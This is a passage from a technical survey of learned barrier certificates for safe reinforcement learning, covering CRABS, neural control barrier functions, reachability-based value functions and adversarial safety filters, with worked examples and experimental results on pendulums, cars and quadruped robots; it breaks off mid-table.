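*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) introduces CRABS, an algorithm built around this search. Its goal is an agent that never enters an unsafe state, even during training. Methods that learn about danger only from costs can't achieve this, because they need unsafe trajectories to learn what to avoid. CRABS instead starts from a safe policy that earns little reward and uses a learned model of the dynamics to predict danger.

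For each state and action, the model returns a set of possible next states. The model is calibrated if this set always contains the true next state. Given a policy π and a starting state s0, h must meet three requirements:

- R1: h(s0) ≥ 0.
- R2: h(s) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- R3: If h(s) ≥ 0 and the agent follows π, then h(s′) ≥ 0 at every next state s′ that the model considers possible.

These are the start, containment and compliance conditions from earlier, and compliance implies feasibility. R3 concerns the actions that π takes, so h may stop being a valid certificate when the policy changes.

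### Building two requirements into the network

CRABS gives h the form

h(s) = 1 − Softplus(f(s) − f(s0)) − B_unsafe(s)

where f is a neural network and Softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. The designer writes B_unsafe by hand so that it is close to 0 at typical safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones.

At the starting state, Softplus(0) is about 0.69, so h(s0) is about 0.31 whatever the network's weights are. At an unsafe state, the formula subtracts more than 1 from a number below 1, so h is negative. So training can't violate R1 or R2 and only has to achieve R3. The formula rules out a certificate that counts every state as safe, which FAC-SIS's loss would accept.

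To write B_unsafe, the designer must know which states are unsafe, but not which are inevitably unsafe. For a limit θ_max on a pole's angle θ, Luo and Ma use max{0, 100·(|θ|/θ_max − 1)}. They write that this equals 1 at the limit, but it is 0 there and reaches 1 only when the angle is 1% over the limit. With the printed formula, h could certify angles slightly beyond the limit. Making the function start to rise slightly below θ_max would fix this.

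### What happens at a counterexample

To train h for R3, CRABS minimises

C*(h) = max of −h(s′) over all s with h(s) ≥ 0 and all s′ that the model considers possible

If the braking car uses h = d − 0.5 − k·v with k = 0.5 and its policy always brakes fully, the state d = 1, v = 1 has h = 0 and is just inside the certified set. After 0.1 seconds the gap is 0.905 metres and the speed is 0.9, so h has fallen to −0.045. No certified state does worse, so C* is 0.045. FAC-SIS would miss this fault if the car had only driven slowly in training. A search over all states would still find it if the model correctly predicts braking at speeds the car hasn't tried.

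Training can remove a counterexample by raising h at the next state, so that the next state counts as safe, or by lowering h at the current state, so that the current state no longer does. Luo and Ma use the envelope theorem to derive a gradient that combines both. The part that lowers h at the current state applies only when the worst state lies on the boundary of the certified set.

In the car example, −h(s′) equals 0.9·k − 0.405, so its slope in k is 0.9. Gradient descent on this part alone would wrongly lower k. The second part adds the slope of h at the current state, which is −1, multiplied by a weight. The weight is 1 here because an extra centimetre of gap raises h equally before and after the step. The total slope is −0.1, so descent raises k. FAC-SIS has no such second part for states inside its certified set, so a violation there can weaken its index.

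### Ten thousand candidate states

Finding the worst state exactly is difficult because the violation can have many local maxima. Luo and Ma found it more efficient and reliable to average the gradients at several of these maxima. CRABS keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which proposes a step towards larger violations for each candidate, with random noise added, and then accepts or rejects it.

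Under the acceptance rule, candidates appear with probability proportional to exp(30·U(s)), where U(s) is the largest −h(s′) the model predicts from s. A state whose violation is 0.1 larger is therefore about 20 times as likely. If a candidate leaves the certified set, the algorithm moves it back. The noise keeps candidates spread out, whereas plain gradient search would tend to send many of them to the same maximum. Since h changes little in one update, the old candidates are good starting points for the next search.

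*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes three methods for finding counterexamples to a Lyapunov function, which certifies stability rather than safety. One follows the gradient of the violation, and another trains a network to generate violating states. The third, particle swarm optimisation, updates a group of candidate states without using gradients, which helps when the networks' activation functions saturate, because the gradient can then vanish even though a worse state exists.

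*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) trains a barrier function together with a policy until the loss is zero at every sampled state. If this doesn't happen within a set number of passes through the data, training restarts from new parameters.

### Keeping the certified set large

The easiest way to remove a counterexample is to stop certifying it. If training did this repeatedly, the certified set could shrink to a small region around s0, and the agent would have nowhere to explore. CRABS therefore adds a penalty with a weight of 0.001:

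Reg(h) = E[max{ĥ(s) − h(s), 0}]

Here ĥ is the barrier function from the previous round. If the penalty were zero at every state, the new certified set would contain the old one. The penalty discourages the set from shrinking but doesn't prevent it. The algorithm averages the penalty over only the search candidates that are still certified, so it acts on a state while h is falling there, but not after the state has left the certified set.

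*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) penalises high values of its certificate, where low values mean safe, in a band around the initial region. It expands the region only after a gradient search has found no violations for several consecutive rounds. It also stores the worst states in a ranked buffer and trains on them again, which should help prevent old violations from returning.

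### The training loop

After receiving a safe initial policy, CRABS repeats four steps:

1. **Collect data.** In each state, the agent draws 100 actions from a noisy version of its policy and looks for one that keeps every predicted next state in the certified set. If it finds none, it uses the policy's own action without noise. The policy in this role is called the safeguard.
2. **Refit the dynamics model.** The model is an ensemble of five neural networks that differ in their initial weights and in the order in which they see the data. Their five average predictions form the set of possible next states.
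3. **Retrain h.** The search looks for certified states that the current policy might leave, and training corrects h there.
4. **Retrain the policy.** A modified soft actor-critic increases reward and treats any action that might leave the certified set as very costly. A separate update then searches for the worst states again and changes the policy's actions there, with h held fixed.

The safeguard depends on how well the last step works. If the new policy still leaves the certified set from some state, the agent starts the next round of data collection with a safeguard that can fail.

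The certified set can grow as the model improves, because R3 must hold for every prediction in the ensemble. Suppose the car's five models put its maximum braking between 0.5 and 1.1 metres per second per second. The certificate must allow for the weakest value, so k must be at least 2, and the car may drive at top speed only when the gap is at least 2.5 metres. After more braking data, the range might narrow to between 0.9 and 1.1. Then k can fall to about 1.11 and the required gap to 1.61 metres. The car can now visit states that were previously off limits, and data from those states can improve the model further. Luo and Ma's plots for a cart-pole task show the certified set growing as the models' predictions move closer together.

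This argument relies on a calibrated model, but five point predictions will almost never include the exact next state. In practice, the argument still works if h at the true next state is no lower than the lowest value of h across the five predicted states. This condition can fail if all five networks make the same mistake, which is plausible because they learn from the same data. Luo and Ma describe calibration as an open problem and the ensemble as a heuristic. They say they don't aim for "end-to-end formal guarantees of safety", since neither the min-max training nor the networks' uncertainty estimates have worst-case guarantees.

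### Results on pendulums and cart-poles

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks. In three of them, the best policy has to operate close to the safety limit.

| Task | State dimensions | Safety limit | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright (pendulum) | 2 | Pole within 1.5 radians of vertical | A vertical pole |
| Tilt (pendulum) | 2 | Pole within 1.5 radians of vertical | Holding the pole at 0.41 radians, the largest angle at which it can balance |
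| Move (cart-pole) | 4 | Pole within 0.2 radians, cart within 0.9 of the centre | A cart far from the centre |
| Swing (cart-pole) | 4 | Pole within 1.5 radians, cart within 0.9 of the centre | Large pole angles |

Luo and Ma ran each algorithm four times. CRABS had no violations during training on any task. The baselines were ordinary soft actor-critic, CPO, and two safe-learning methods, Recovery RL and SQRL. They needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on the simple two-dimensional pendulum, and several hundred were reported elsewhere. Soft actor-critic earned the highest reward on Move and Swing, but CRABS earned a reasonable reward on all four tasks and learned faster at the start.

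Sixteen runs without a violation are strong evidence of an improvement over the baselines, but they are compatible with a violation in up to about 17% of runs. CRABS also had the advantage of starting from a policy that had tested as safe. To get this policy, Luo and Ma trained soft actor-critic for 100,000 steps, tested it every 10,000 and kept the first safe version. They didn't count any violations in this preliminary run. On Move and Swing, the dynamics models also began with 500 safe trajectories. The two safe-learning baselines had 40,000 steps of earlier data, whose violations Luo and Ma didn't count either. But only CRABS had a formula for the unsafe states, while the baselines had to learn about them from violations.

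Luo and Ma also replaced the learned h with a fixed, handcrafted one. This version earned little reward and had many violations. They suggest that the safeguard sometimes couldn't find an action that stayed in the certified set, which would be a failure of feasibility. They don't give the handcrafted formula, so it's unclear whether a better one would have worked. But the experiment shows that the safeguard and the learned model are not enough when the certificate is poor.

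All this took about 12 hours of computing per run on the first three tasks and 60 on Swing, 33 of them for training h. Luo and Ma identify the dynamics model as the main obstacle to larger problems. A system with more state variables needs much more data before a model can predict long trajectories. In their experiments, learning an accurate and calibrated model became harder even for the kinds of states already in the training data. They conclude that scaling up will require either better models or an algorithm that tolerates larger model errors.

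### Searching for states with no safe action

The search can handle more dimensions when the dynamics are known. In *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022) trained a certificate for a simulated quadcopter with a pendulum balanced on top. The system has ten state variables and four inputs. The controller must keep both the quadcopter and the pendulum from tipping too far.

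They don't train a policy. Their search looks for a feasibility failure, a boundary state where even the best available input can't stop the index φ from rising. The violation at a state x is

L(x) = min over inputs u of φ′(x, u)

where φ′ is the rate of change of φ. As in the sum-of-squares method, only the extreme inputs need checking, so the algorithm can compute L exactly.

The algorithm has two parts, a critic and a learner. The critic moves 500 states along the boundary of the certified set towards larger values of L. Half start at random points and half where the previous search ended. The learner then changes φ to reduce L at the worst of these states.

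As in CRABS, the network's form takes care of containment. If ρ ≤ 0 defines the designer's safe set, Liu and colleagues replace ρ with

ρ*(x) = (N(x) − N(x_e))² + ρ(x)

where N is a neural network and x_e is a state that any reasonable certified set should include, such as the balanced position. The squared term is never negative, so training can shrink the designer's set but can't enlarge it. At x_e the term is zero, so the set is never empty.

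Training needed many counterexamples at once. With only one, fixing a fault can create another elsewhere, and training didn't finish. With 50 or 100, it took under two hours, and with 500 it took 11 hours because of the extra sampling. Adding a loss term that rewards the network for moving states into the certified set more than tripled the set's volume in one comparison.

| Method | Boundary states with a suitable input | Simulations that stayed inside | Volume relative to the learned set |
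|---|---|---|---|
| Learned index | 99.0% | 99.0–99.6% | 1 |
| Hand-designed index | 78.7% | 78.7–80.3% | 53.9 |
| Model predictive control | – | 99.1–99.5% | 0.08 |

The hand-designed set was far larger, but it included states with rotation that was too fast. Model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of inputs at every step, was about as safe as the learned index, but from far fewer starting states.

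Each simulation ended just after the system first reached the boundary, but a system that returns repeatedly would face the remaining risk each time. The 99% figure also doesn't measure how bad the exceptions can be. At boundary states with no suitable input, φ rose at an average rate of 1.75 even under the best input. When the researchers gave the critic more samples and time than it had during training, it found a state where the rate was 15.19. A search that finds nothing may therefore just be too weak, and ruling out all counterexamples requires formal verification.

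The results come from one of five training runs, which Liu and colleagues chose for its balance of safety and volume. They report that all five trained successfully. Their method needs a known, deterministic model, which they list as a limitation, so it can't learn from a robot's experience alone.

### Certifying most of the boundary

Another method is to check the boundary piece by piece and send the failures back to training. *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions* (Qin, Weng and Gao, 2022) applies this method to simulated cars that follow a track. Qin, Weng and Gao first trained a driving policy with soft actor-critic, then trained a barrier function for that policy. The barrier function follows the h-style convention of being positive at safe states.

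One study divided the space around the boundary of a car's certified set into small cells. For each cell, it calculated a lower bound on how fast the barrier function rises under the policy. If the bound is positive, the car can't leave the set through that cell. The study added the states that failed this check to the training data, labelled each one safe or unsafe according to its nearest neighbours, and trained again.

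They call the result an ε-barrier function, where ε limits the share of the boundary's area on which the condition may fail.

| Simulator | Dimensions of the barrier | Retraining rounds | Share of boundary certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car without tyre slip | 3 | 50 | 99.05% |
| Car with tyre slip | 2 | 440 | 86.4% |
| TORCS racing simulator | 2 | 587 | 91.14% |

Retraining mattered. For the car with tyre slip, more than half of the initial boundary failed the check.

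A certified share of 99% doesn't mean that the car stays safe 99% of the time, because the policy could steer most trajectories, or none, towards the remaining 1%. Qin and colleagues therefore propose a monitor that works backwards from the uncertified parts and alerts a human driver if the car could reach one within 50 time steps. They also started some training episodes from boundary states, which helped the policy learn better.

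Even the certified parts depend on assumptions. The method estimates the car's dynamics from sampled transitions and assumes they change smoothly between samples. In the two harder simulators, the barrier function uses only the car's distance and angle from the track, and the method fills in missing variables such as speed from the most similar recorded state. The researchers used fewer dimensions partly because each added dimension multiplies the number of cells. CRABS avoids this problem by using moving candidates.

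### A barrier inside a planner

CRABS uses its model to train a policy network. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses a planner instead. Its algorithm, PECTS, learns a barrier function and an ensemble of dynamics models together. At each step, PECTS samples action sequences, simulates them with the ensemble and replaces the parts that break the barrier condition. It then carries out the first action of the best remaining sequence.

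In PECTS, the unsafe states aren't known in advance, so a sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. Training penalises h where it conflicts with these labels, and adds another penalty at visited states where the barrier condition fails. PECTS doesn't search adversarially over states, so training can miss faults at states the robot hasn't visited, as it can in FAC-SIS.

Because the robot's motion is partly random, the condition concerns the expected value of h, which must be at least κ·h(s) after one step, with κ = 0.95. This expectation is hard to compute for a neural network, so the planner requires

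h(μ) − κ·h(s) − L·√(tr Σ) ≥ 0

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the predicted next state. L limits how quickly h can change from one state to another, and the network's design enforces it. The last term is a safety margin that grows with the predicted noise. If the planner repeatedly finds no acceptable sequence, it enters a recovery mode that ignores reward and tries to make the left side as large as possible.

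Kaypak and colleagues also bound the probability of leaving the certified set within K steps. They start from an earlier theorem:

P(exit) ≤ T(κᴷ·h(s)/δ, σ·√K/δ), with T(λ, ξ) = (ξ²/(λ + ξ²))^(λ + ξ²)·e^λ

Here σ limits the standard deviation of h after one step, and δ is the furthest that h can fall below its expected value in one step. The network's output lies between −1 and 1, so δ = 2 is always valid, but it makes the bound very loose because real one-step deviations are usually much smaller. The new theorem allows a smaller δ and adds to the bound the probability that some step exceeds it. For Gaussian noise, the added term is K·exp(−δ²/(2σ²)). The theorem also replaces √K with a smaller factor, because noise from early steps has partly faded by the end.

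For the noise in the simulated Ackermann car, which steers like an ordinary car, σ is about 0.0013. If h is 0.1, the old bound for 25 steps is about 0.9, while the new one is below 0.001. For 50 steps, the new bound rises to about 0.37, mainly because κᴷ falls from 0.28 to 0.08. A step lasts 0.02 seconds, so at this value of h the new bound is useful for half a second, weak for a full second, and uninformative over a 1,000-step episode.

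The bound also requires the certified set to contain no unsafe states, and the barrier condition to hold for the real system. Kaypak and colleagues prove that the barrier condition holds if the planner's margin exceeds L times the model's combined error in mean and spread. They don't measure this error in their experiments, and they calculate the plotted bounds from the true noise distribution, which a robot wouldn't know.

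Kaypak and colleagues tested three simulated robots on two tasks each, with five training runs per task and 200 test episodes per run. PECTS was safe in all 6,000 episodes. A similar planner that used a learned safety classifier instead of the barrier function was also safe in every episode of five tasks, but in only 89.5% of episodes of the sixth. The barrier function therefore seems to help, although it wasn't necessary for safety on most of these tasks. These results cover only trained controllers. The researchers don't give the number of violations during learning, but they do report that the recovery mode activated in early training and became increasingly rare.

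For one robot, which the planner controls through acceleration, the sensor enlarges each obstacle in proportion to the square of the approach speed. Braking distance also grows with the square of speed, so the designers supplied by hand some of what the barrier function was supposed to learn. They acknowledge that such robots need a complex sensor and plan to use barrier functions that account for the delay between force and distance.

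Planning at every step is also slow. Chauhan and Garg (2026), in *BarrierFormer*, move the lookahead into training. A transformer predicts the robot's next states and actions, and a learned barrier function checks each predicted step. The method combines the violations v₀, …, v_(H−1) into

V = (1/β)·ln((1/H)·Σ exp(β·v_k))

which approaches the largest violation as β grows. The search for the worst case is therefore over moments in a predicted trajectory, not over the whole state space. During training, an optimiser calculates corrected actions and the policy learns to imitate them. The trained policy needs neither a model nor an optimiser, but the corrections come from the simulator's true dynamics, so training still depends on having one.

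## Can a certificate be learned from experience without a dynamics model?

FAC-SIS needs no equations of motion, but someone has to supply the formula whose three coefficients it tunes. CRABS can learn a certificate of almost any shape, but it needs a model to predict what happens in states the agent hasn't visited. Other methods try to avoid both requirements by replacing the formula with a neural network and training it on observed transitions, each consisting of a state, the action the agent took and the state that followed. Kushwaha and Biron find that research on Lyapunov and barrier functions in reinforcement learning has moved decisively towards such model-free methods since 2017.

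### Turning the barrier conditions into a loss

*Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) turns the three conditions for a barrier function into a loss that a network can minimise. With positive values counted as safe, a common way to write such a loss for a network h is to add three averages:

- over starting states, max{m − h(s), 0}
- over unsafe states, max{m + h(s), 0}
- over transitions that begin in the certified set, max{κ·h(s) − h(s′), 0}

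Here κ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast h may fall. Without the small positive margin m, setting h = 0 everywhere would give a loss of zero. The term for unsafe states penalises a network that certifies every state.

If no state violates any of the three conditions, h is a valid barrier function and the policy is safe. But finding the worst violation of each condition is an optimisation problem, and solving three of these at every training step would take too much computation. The 2020 paper therefore uses sampled states, and notes that minimising the loss on the samples may not make it zero at every state.

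Yang, Jiang and colleagues train a barrier network and a policy together in *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate* (2023). They penalise violations of the barrier conditions on transitions that the policy collects. The next state is in the data, so the algorithm doesn't need a model to predict it.

A certificate trained this way describes the current policy. If that policy brakes too late, the data include cars leaving the certified set from states where a better policy could have stopped, and training lowers h at those states. As the policy improves, the certified set can grow again.

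### Why one step is not enough

Suppose a car coasts towards a wall and breaches the minimum gap five steps later. Early in training, the network gives every legal state a value of 0.3 and every unsafe state −0.3. The one-step condition h(s′) ≥ κ·h(s) then fails only at the last legal state, although the breach may have been unavoidable for several steps. Training lowers h at that state, which makes the condition fail at the state before it. The correction moves back along the trajectory about one step at a time, and earlier states keep their wrong values until it reaches them.

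Yang and colleagues extend the condition to several steps. If h may fall by at most a factor of κ per step, then after n steps it must satisfy

h(s_(t+n)) ≥ κⁿ·h(s_t)

With n up to 5, the condition fails at once at all five legal states in the example.

A long window causes variance, because the outcome five steps later also depends on the four actions in between, some of which the agent may have chosen at random to explore. One bad exploratory action can then lower h at several earlier states that were fine. A short window instead causes bias, because it relies on the network's own faulty value for the next state. Yang and colleagues' multi-step loss is meant to balance bias and variance.

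### Constraining the policy with recorded actions

The policy must also learn to meet the multi-step condition. FAC-SIS uses an extra critic for this, while Yang and colleagues use importance sampling, which weights each recorded action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it.

For example, suppose in some state the old policy braked half the time and coasted half the time. Coasting violated the condition by 0.2 and braking met it, so the average violation was 0.1. A candidate policy that coasts only a quarter of the time gives the coasting samples a weight of 0.5 and the braking samples a weight of 1.5. The estimated violation falls to 0.05, so the learner can detect the improvement without a model of the dynamics.

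The estimate is an average, and it is reliable only while the new policy stays close to the old one. Kushwaha and Biron warn that methods that build barrier constraints into the policy update often enforce safety only in expectation, so the policy can still violate the constraints in rarely visited states.

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation on classic control tasks, robot collision avoidance in Safety Gym, and driving in MetaDrive. They report near-zero violations and high reward compared with the baselines. They also report that, on several tasks, the certificates identified the states from which the agent could stay safe. The tasks are more varied than those used to test FAC-SIS, and the driving scenes would be hard to describe with one distance and one closing speed. *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control* (2023) presents a related method, with tests that included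 a real quadrotor navigating in two dimensions. Its certificate is also learned from data alone, and combines a barrier function with a Lyapunov function to cover reaching a goal as well as staying safe.

### A value function that is already a barrier

A barrier loss accepts any function that meets the conditions, including one with a needlessly small certified set. Reachability analysis instead defines one particular function. Let g(s) be the current safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the minimum distance. The safety value function V(s) is the smallest margin that the best policy can maintain from s onwards. If each action has only one possible outcome, V satisfies

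V(s) = min{g(s), max over actions of V(s′)}

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst future margin, and the agent can influence only the future one.

For the braking car, g = d − 0.5, and the best policy is to brake fully. Stopping takes v²/2 metres, so

V = d − 0.5 − v²/2

At d = 1 and v = 1, V is 0. After 0.1 seconds of full braking, the car is at d = 0.905 and v = 0.9, and V is still 0, as the recursion requires. At d = 0.8 and v = 1, V is −0.2, and the car will come 0.2 metres too close.

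The recursion makes V a barrier function. If V(s) ≥ 0, then g(s) ≥ V(s) ≥ 0, so s is not an unsafe state, which gives containment. The recursion also implies that some action leads to a state s′ with V(s′) ≥ V(s) ≥ 0, which gives feasibility.

No valid certificate can certify more states than V. If any policy can keep the agent safe forever from state s, the smallest margin along its path is at least 0, so V(s), the largest such margin any policy can achieve, is also at least 0. Other valid certificates can certify far fewer states. At 0.5 metres per second, for example, the car's index with k = 1 requires a gap of 1 metre, whereas V requires only 0.625 metres.

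### What discounting does to the certificate

An agent can't learn V directly from the recursion, because the recursion has other solutions. If no margin is ever below −1, then V = −1 everywhere also satisfies it, although this function certifies nothing. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses a discounted version, following earlier work. With positive values counted as safe and the best action taken at each step, it is

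V(s) = (1 − γ)·g(s) + γ·min{g(s), max over actions of V(s′)}

For γ below 1 this has a single solution, and repeated updates approach it. But that solution may not be a barrier function. Suppose a robot has a margin of 0.3 for another n steps, after which its margin is −0.2 forever, whatever it does. The exact value is −0.2. The discounted value is

0.3 − 0.5·γⁿ

With γ = 0.99, this is positive whenever the violation is at least 51 steps away. The robot is inside the certified set 51 steps before the violation and outside it one step later, so the set is not forward invariant. Raising γ to 0.999 only moves the problem to 511 steps, and learning usually becomes slower and less stable as γ approaches 1.

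Discounting can overestimate a state's safety value but never underestimate it, because the formula mixes in some of the present margin, which is never lower than the worst margin from now on. The discounted certified set therefore contains every state that can be kept safe, and may also contain some that can't.

Incomplete training can make the network's output too high or too low. For the car at d = 0.97 and v = 1, the exact value is −0.03, so a network whose output is 0.05 too high certifies a state from which the car can't stop in time. A designer can restore containment by using the smaller of g(s) and the network's output, but no such simple correction restores feasibility.

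### Learning the value together with a policy

A policy that always takes the action with the highest V is as safe as possible and often useless. The braking car would simply stop. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm, RCRL, that trains a single policy for both reward and safety. It removes the maximum from the recursion and learns the value of the current policy π instead:

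V^π(s) = min{g(s), V^π(s′)}

where s′ is the state that π leads to. From each starting state that some policy can keep safe, RCRL maximises the reward subject to V^π(s) ≥ 0. From the others it tries to make the worst violation as small as possible.

Nobody knows in advance which starting states allow a policy to keep the agent safe, so RCRL uses a capped multiplier network like the one in FAC-SIS. Where no policy can keep the agent safe, the multiplier reaches its cap, and the policy is trained mainly to reduce the violation.

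FAC-SIS can remove a violation by weakening the safety index, but in RCRL the certificate is a critic trained only to predict the worst margin. At an unsafe state, its training target is never above g(s), which is negative. The certificate can still be wrong, but training doesn't favor overestimating the margin.

The critics learn fastest, then the policy, then the multipliers. The paper proves that training at these different speeds converges to a locally optimal policy, but the proof covers only finite sets of states and actions. It also shows that a policy satisfying all the constraints has the largest possible certified set if the starting states include every state that can be made safe. This follows almost directly from the constraints, which then require the policy to be safe from each of those states.

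In the simplest experiment, an object moving along a line must stay between −5 and 5, and the agent can accelerate it by at most 0.5 in either direction. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v², so an object moving outwards from the centre at speed 2 must be within 1 of the centre to stop in time. The set of safe states that RCRL learned closely matched the one that a numerical solver computed. A planner with a hand-chosen barrier function certified a smaller set.

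In another test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted altitudes of 0.5 to 1.5 metres. RCRL stayed within the limits and followed the circle accurately inside them. A version with a handcrafted barrier function also stayed within the limits, but its barrier counted almost any vertical speed as unsafe, so the quadrotor only moved horizontally instead of following the circle. In Safety Gym, where the policies used 76 or 112 sensor readings, RCRL again had the fewest violations, and its return was similar to or higher than those of the versions with handcrafted energy functions. The paper doesn't compare RCRL with FAC-SIS.

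RCRL has more violations early in training, which the paper attributes to the policy exploring the edge of what is safe instead of staying well inside it. RCRL's critic is also harder to learn than the one in FAC-SIS, which predicts only the next step, because whether a state is safe may depend on something that happens hundreds of steps later.

### Training against an adversary

Real machines also face gusts, pushes and slippery floors. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions through Adversarial Reinforcement*, treat the disturbance d as an opponent. Their recursion is

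V(x) = min{g(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′)}

where u is the control action and x′ is the state that follows from x, u and d. The disturbance responds after seeing the action, which gives it an advantage. If a wet road can cut the car's braking from 1 to as little as 0.8, the worst case is always 0.8, so V = d − 0.5 − v²/1.6 with d as the gap. The car now needs a gap of 1.125 metres at top speed.

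A normal barrier filter checks whether h will be high enough at the next state, which requires a model to predict that state. Oh and colleagues avoid this with a function that takes the action and the disturbance as inputs:

Q(x, u, d) = min{g(x), V(x′)}

An agent can learn Q from recorded transitions. The filter then chooses the action closest to the one the task controller wants, subject to

min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

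where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. Once Q and V are available, nothing in this constraint refers to the equations of motion.

If V(x) ≥ 0, at least one action meets the constraint. The safest action has a worst-case Q of exactly V(x), which is at least β(V(x)). Any action that meets the constraint leads to a state where V is at least β(V(x)), which is nonnegative, so the same argument applies at the next step. As before, the proof requires the exact V and Q.

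### How the filter intervenes

The older type of filter lets the task controller act until its next action could make V negative, then switches to the safest action. For example, the car on a dry road at d = 1.5 and v = 1 has V = 0.5. If its task controller never brakes, this filter lets the car coast for five steps of 0.1 seconds, then brakes fully. With an exact V, the car stops right at the limit. If the learned V is 0.1 too high, the filter waits one step longer and the car stops 0.1 metres too close.

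With β(r) = 0.9·r, the new filter lets V fall by at most 10% per step. Coasting would lower V from 0.5 to 0.4, so the filter brakes immediately, at about 0.49 m/s². It intervenes earlier and more gently than the previous filter. But if the controller kept pushing towards the wall, a constant error of 0.1 would eventually cause this filter to make mistakes too.

### Learning Q, and the quadruped test

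Training involves a critic that estimates Q, a controller trained to raise Q and a disturbance policy trained to lower it. The disturbance policy learns faster than the controller, following the same two-speed principle as the min-max methods discussed earlier. The critic's target is discounted, so even a perfect fit wouldn't give the exact Q in the proof.

At this point the disturbance policy has learned to oppose only one controller, but the filter may choose actions that this controller never would. Oh and colleagues therefore train the disturbance policy further against controllers saved at different stages of several training runs. During operation, the filter uses this policy's response in place of the minimum over d. They prove that the constraint then also covers disturbance policies close to the learned one, provided the learned policy is the worst in its neighbourhood. A very different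 and stronger disturbance could still defeat the filter.

On a disturbed pendulum, the learned certified set was much larger than the sets of two hand-designed barriers and close to the largest possible set, which the researchers computed on a grid. All three filters kept the pendulum safe in all 20 of their trajectories, so the test shows that the learned set was less cautious, but not that it was safer.

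The harder test used a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with 36 state variables and 12 control inputs. A simple controller was meant to walk the robot in one direction. A disturbance of up to 50 newtons could push its body at any point and in any direction. A trial failed if a monitored corner of the body came within 0.1 metres of the ground.

| Method | Safe trials out of 50 |
|---|---|
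| New Q-CBF filter | 50 (100%) |
| Switching filter | 19 (38%) |
| No filter | 8 (16%) |

The switching filter also kept alternating between its two modes, so the robot made little progress. Oh and colleagues attribute the filter's failures to errors in the learned value, made worse by its late intervention.

The difference between 100% and 38% is far too large to be due to chance, although 50 safe trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The test also favoured the new filter, because the disturbance came from the same learned policy that the filter used to predict the worst case.

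Oh and colleagues train the certificate separately from the task policy. The controller in the adversarial training learns only to stay safe, and the filter is applied to the walking controller afterwards. One filter could therefore be used for several tasks, but the task controller never learns from the filter's corrections, whereas in joint training it would. The method also needs a simulator in which an adversary can push the robot over as often as training requires, though it doesn't need the simulator's equations.

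### Predicting a fall half a second ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) returns to joint training but gives its critic an easier task, which is to estimate whether the robot will get through the next H steps without a failure that ends the episode. Each recorded state is labelled 1 if the robot got through those steps and 0 if it failed. The weight of a 0 label shrinks by a factor of 0.95 for each step before the failure, so a fall 25 steps away has 28% of the weight of an immediate one.

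An additional loss term encourages the critic's score to behave like a barrier function. On each safe transition, the score should lose at most half of its margin above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the score is 0.9, the next score should be at least 0.7.

Failures become rare as the policy improves, so a critic trained only on recent data could get worse at recognizing them. Ju and colleagues therefore keep safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draw only 20% of each batch from the safe buffer. But an old unsafe label comes from a failure of an old policy, and the current policy might recover from the same state. These examples may therefore make the critic too pessimistic. The algorithm trains five critics in parallel and relies on the more pessimistic ones.

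In the version that needs no dynamics model, the critic takes both the state and the action as inputs. A shield corrects each action that would let the score fall too fast. It approximates the score as a straight-line function of the action near the proposed one, so the smallest correction has an explicit formula:

u = u₀ + a·max{c − a·u₀, 0}/(‖a‖² + σ²/λ_s)

Here u₀ is the proposed action, a is the gradient of the score with respect to the action, and c is the value that a·u must reach. The term with σ, the disagreement among the five critics, weakens the correction when they are uncertain. With the paper's λ_s of 1,000, this weakening matters mainly where the gradient is close to zero. The policy learns with proximal policy optimisation, plus a loss term that pulls its actions towards the corrected ones.

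Ju and colleagues also tried a critic that takes only the state as input and relies on the simulator's standard physics to predict the next state. On uneven ground with strong pushes, these predictions could be wrong. In one run, predicted safety dropped sharply when the robot was fine, and the shield corrected actions unnecessarily. The version without a model did better under pushes, while the version with one did better when frequent noise disturbed the actions.

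On a simulated Go2, the shielded policies fell less often than an ordinary policy or one with a neural barrier that looks one step ahead, under both action noise and pushes. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the critic became harder to train and overly cautious. But the paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so it isn't clear which value the main experiments used.

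The researchers also compared their critic with SafeFall, an existing method for predicting falls, under pushes:

| Measure | Flat ground: new critic | Flat ground: SafeFall | Uneven ground: new critic | Uneven ground: SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes judged safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes judged unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
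| Steps of warning before a fall | 30 | 12 | 25 | 17 |

The new critic gave more warning and missed fewer falls, but it raised more false alarms. Its error rates are uncertain because the figures are inconsistent. If it misjudged only 8.0% of unsafe episodes and 7.4% of safe ones, its accuracy on flat ground should be about 92%, not 62%. Even if the error rates are right, the critic misses more than one in six unsafe episodes on uneven ground, so it is useful as an alarm but is not a certificate. Its prediction also covers only the next H steps, so a robot that will certainly fall at step H + 1 can correctly receive the label 1.

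### What a network gives up against three coefficients

| Approach | What it can represent | What training needs | What a check involves |
|---|---|---|---|
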